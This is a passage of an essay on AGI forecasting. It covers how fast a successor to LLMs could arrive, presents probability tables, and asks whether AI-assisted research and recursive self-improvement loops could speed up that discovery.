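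#### Reasons to expect a fast path

Byrnes thinks the successor to LLMs could develop faster than LLMs did. Researchers in 2018 had much less computing power, cruder software and fewer experts in running a program across thousands of chips. He presumes that with today's resources, they would have built today's LLMs years earlier. As an example of better software, he mentions a 2023 feature of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building neural networks, that makes some programs run up to twice as fast.

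Byrnes also believes that the human brain needs much less computing power than today's LLMs, a view he calls controversial. Bouchard's post uses a common estimate that the brain performs about $10^{18}$ operations a second. Matching that rate would take about 2,500 chips of the kind companies rented in 2024, at a total of roughly $5,000 an hour. A large company can easily afford this, but a university researcher who wants to test a strange idea for several months can't. If Byrnes is right, far more people could do the experiments. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary so widely that we can't rule out either view.

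Developers of a new approach would also have to repeat some of what LLM companies have done since 2020, such as making the system reliable and teaching it to use tools. How much of the existing work they could reuse depends on the design. LeCun's and Sutton's systems could probably learn in practice environments that companies built for LLMs, but a network that doesn't predict text couldn't directly reuse an LLM's weights.

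### Adding up the stages

The next table uses Alexander's curve for the time to discovery, counted from the end of 2026, and several guesses for the time from discovery to AGI. Two years is the top of Byrnes's range for an approach that has already produced impressive results. Seven years is the figure Bouchard thought extremely unlikely, and twelve years is LeCun's minimum.

| Years from discovery to AGI | AGI by the end of 2032 | AGI by the end of 2040 | Median date | Date if the discovery has already happened |
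|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 57% | 2037 | 2028 |
| 4 | 18% | 53% | 2039 | 2030 |
| 7 | 0% | 44% | 2042 | 2033 |
| 12 | 0% | 18% | 2047 | 2038 |

All these figures except those in the final column assume that researchers need only one main idea and have not yet found it. The earlier worked example used a 15 per cent chance of AGI by 2032 if LLMs are the wrong path, which corresponds to a gap of about four and a half years between discovery and AGI. Lengthening that gap from two years to seven cuts the chance of AGI by 2032 from 31 per cent to zero, but delays the median by only five years. So people who disagree about how long the later stages take can give very different chances of AGI in the next few years but much closer ones for the middle of the century.

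If the discovery has already happened, AGI comes nine years before the median date in every row. We might therefore learn more about the delay by surveying how far each existing alternative has progressed than by refining Lindy's law.

### Could LLMs find their own successor?

All these waiting times assume that people do the research at about the usual pace. In March 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, advised a room of students to use AI to look for a successor to the transformer. He said he would bet on "another new architecture", as large an improvement on transformers as transformers were on the LSTM, the earlier design for networks that process text.

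Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as a retreat. Fourteen months earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and now he was predicting a breakthrough that he didn't claim to have made. Altman conceded that better designs probably exist, but he didn't say that AGI requires one, and he thought AI systems had become good enough to help find one. Someone who doubts that LLMs can become AGI could accept everything he said and still move their AGI forecast earlier.

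AI systems have already improved the way companies train AI. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses LLMs to write and improve programs. It made one part of Gemini's software 23 per cent faster, which cut training time by 1 per cent, so that part must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. The saving is useful, but designing a new architecture would be a much bigger advance.

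#### An avalanche in 2027?

In OpenAI's post on its pretraining losses, Pachocki considers a much larger effect possible. He thinks pretraining research could conceivably see a sudden run of discoveries, like the recent one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. He admits that pretraining research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but notes that researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

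Many better pretraining methods would mostly improve LLMs and might not lead to a different approach. An AI system can test a pretraining idea by training a small model and checking whether its loss falls. But a system that learns from experience on the job might begin with a worse loss than an ordinary LLM, and some of LeCun's networks don't assign probabilities to words, so they have no comparable loss. If companies tell AI systems that do research to reduce loss, those systems will probably reject the alternatives that a sceptic thinks we need.

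Anthropic has published some measures of how much of this research AI already does. In *When AI builds itself*, from June, it said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The rise is steep, but the figure covers work at a company that develops LLMs, so we can't tell from it whether Claude had any ideas that would lead away from them.

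#### Good engineers, weak researchers

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the harder part of the job. They gave AI agents the main research questions of two good papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power for each question, and the two papers' authors judged the results.

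The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. Most of the work used Claude Opus 4.8. The team also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers and got similar results.

Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge an answer harshly because it differs from their own. Both models are also older than GPT-6 Astra and the version of Claude that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the test resembles the search for a new approach more than most benchmarks do, because no program could measure the agents' progress. The result also fits with the Riemann proof, for which a mathematician chose the approach and software checked the steps.

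If the result holds for newer models, LLMs would help much more with the later stages than with the discovery. Scaling up a new approach takes a lot of engineering, such as rewriting software for new networks and working out why training runs fail. A person with the right idea and a thousand LLMs working as competent engineers might get from a paper to a large model much faster than OpenAI did after 2017.

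#### Does the feedback have to sustain itself?

Many forecasts of very fast progress rely on a loop in which better AI does better research, which produces better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models such loops. It measures the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

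As a simplified example, suppose a 1 per cent improvement in AI raises research output by 1 per cent, which improves AI by another 0.5 per cent. The product of the two effects is 0.5, so the next rounds add 0.25 per cent, 0.125 per cent and so on, for a total improvement of 2 per cent. If the product were above one, each round would be larger than the last. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues from existing data suggests that the loops are still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger. They published it in September, before METR reported that AI had probably caused most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace.

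This is a serious objection to forecasts of explosive progress, but a weaker one to the idea that LLMs could find their successor, because a single discovery doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration. In the example, the loop died out but still doubled the effect of the original improvement. A temporary doubling in the speed of research could bring the discovery forward by years.

#### How LLM spending could pay off on the wrong path

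Suppose the work after the discovery takes four years. On Alexander's curve, the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 is then 18 per cent if LLMs are the wrong path. Now suppose that help from LLMs doubles the speed of the search, so that each year counts as two. The chance that the discovery takes more than $t$ years becomes

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{9}{9+2t}$$

and the chance of AGI by 2032 rises to 31 per cent. If AI engineers also cut the later work from four years to three, it rises to 40 per cent.

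The sceptic from the earlier example gives LLMs a 30 per cent chance of being the right path. This increase of 22 points applies to the other 70 per cent, so it adds about 15 points to her overall forecast, compared with only 3 points from the direct effect of the extra spending in that example. These numbers are invented, and it would take a lot of spending to make LLMs this helpful. But by the same reasoning, somebody who is nearly certain that LLMs will never be AGI could still expect money spent on them to bring AGI closer.

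In that case, the third premise of the wrong-path argument, that money spent on LLMs buys only scale and the usual kinds of improvement, would be false, because the money would also have bought systems that can do research. To defend the premise, a critic has to argue that LLMs can't do this research either, perhaps because finding a new approach takes the same ability to build new concepts that they are supposed to lack. The two case studies give this view some support, but they can't show whether the next models will have the same weakness.

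The benefit also depends on what people ask the models to do. A company that sells LLMs will use its best AI researchers to improve LLMs, as OpenAI and Anthropic do now. Start-ups working on alternatives can usually rent the same models, but they have to pay for their own experiments and may have to wait for the newest versions, such as the one behind the Riemann proof.
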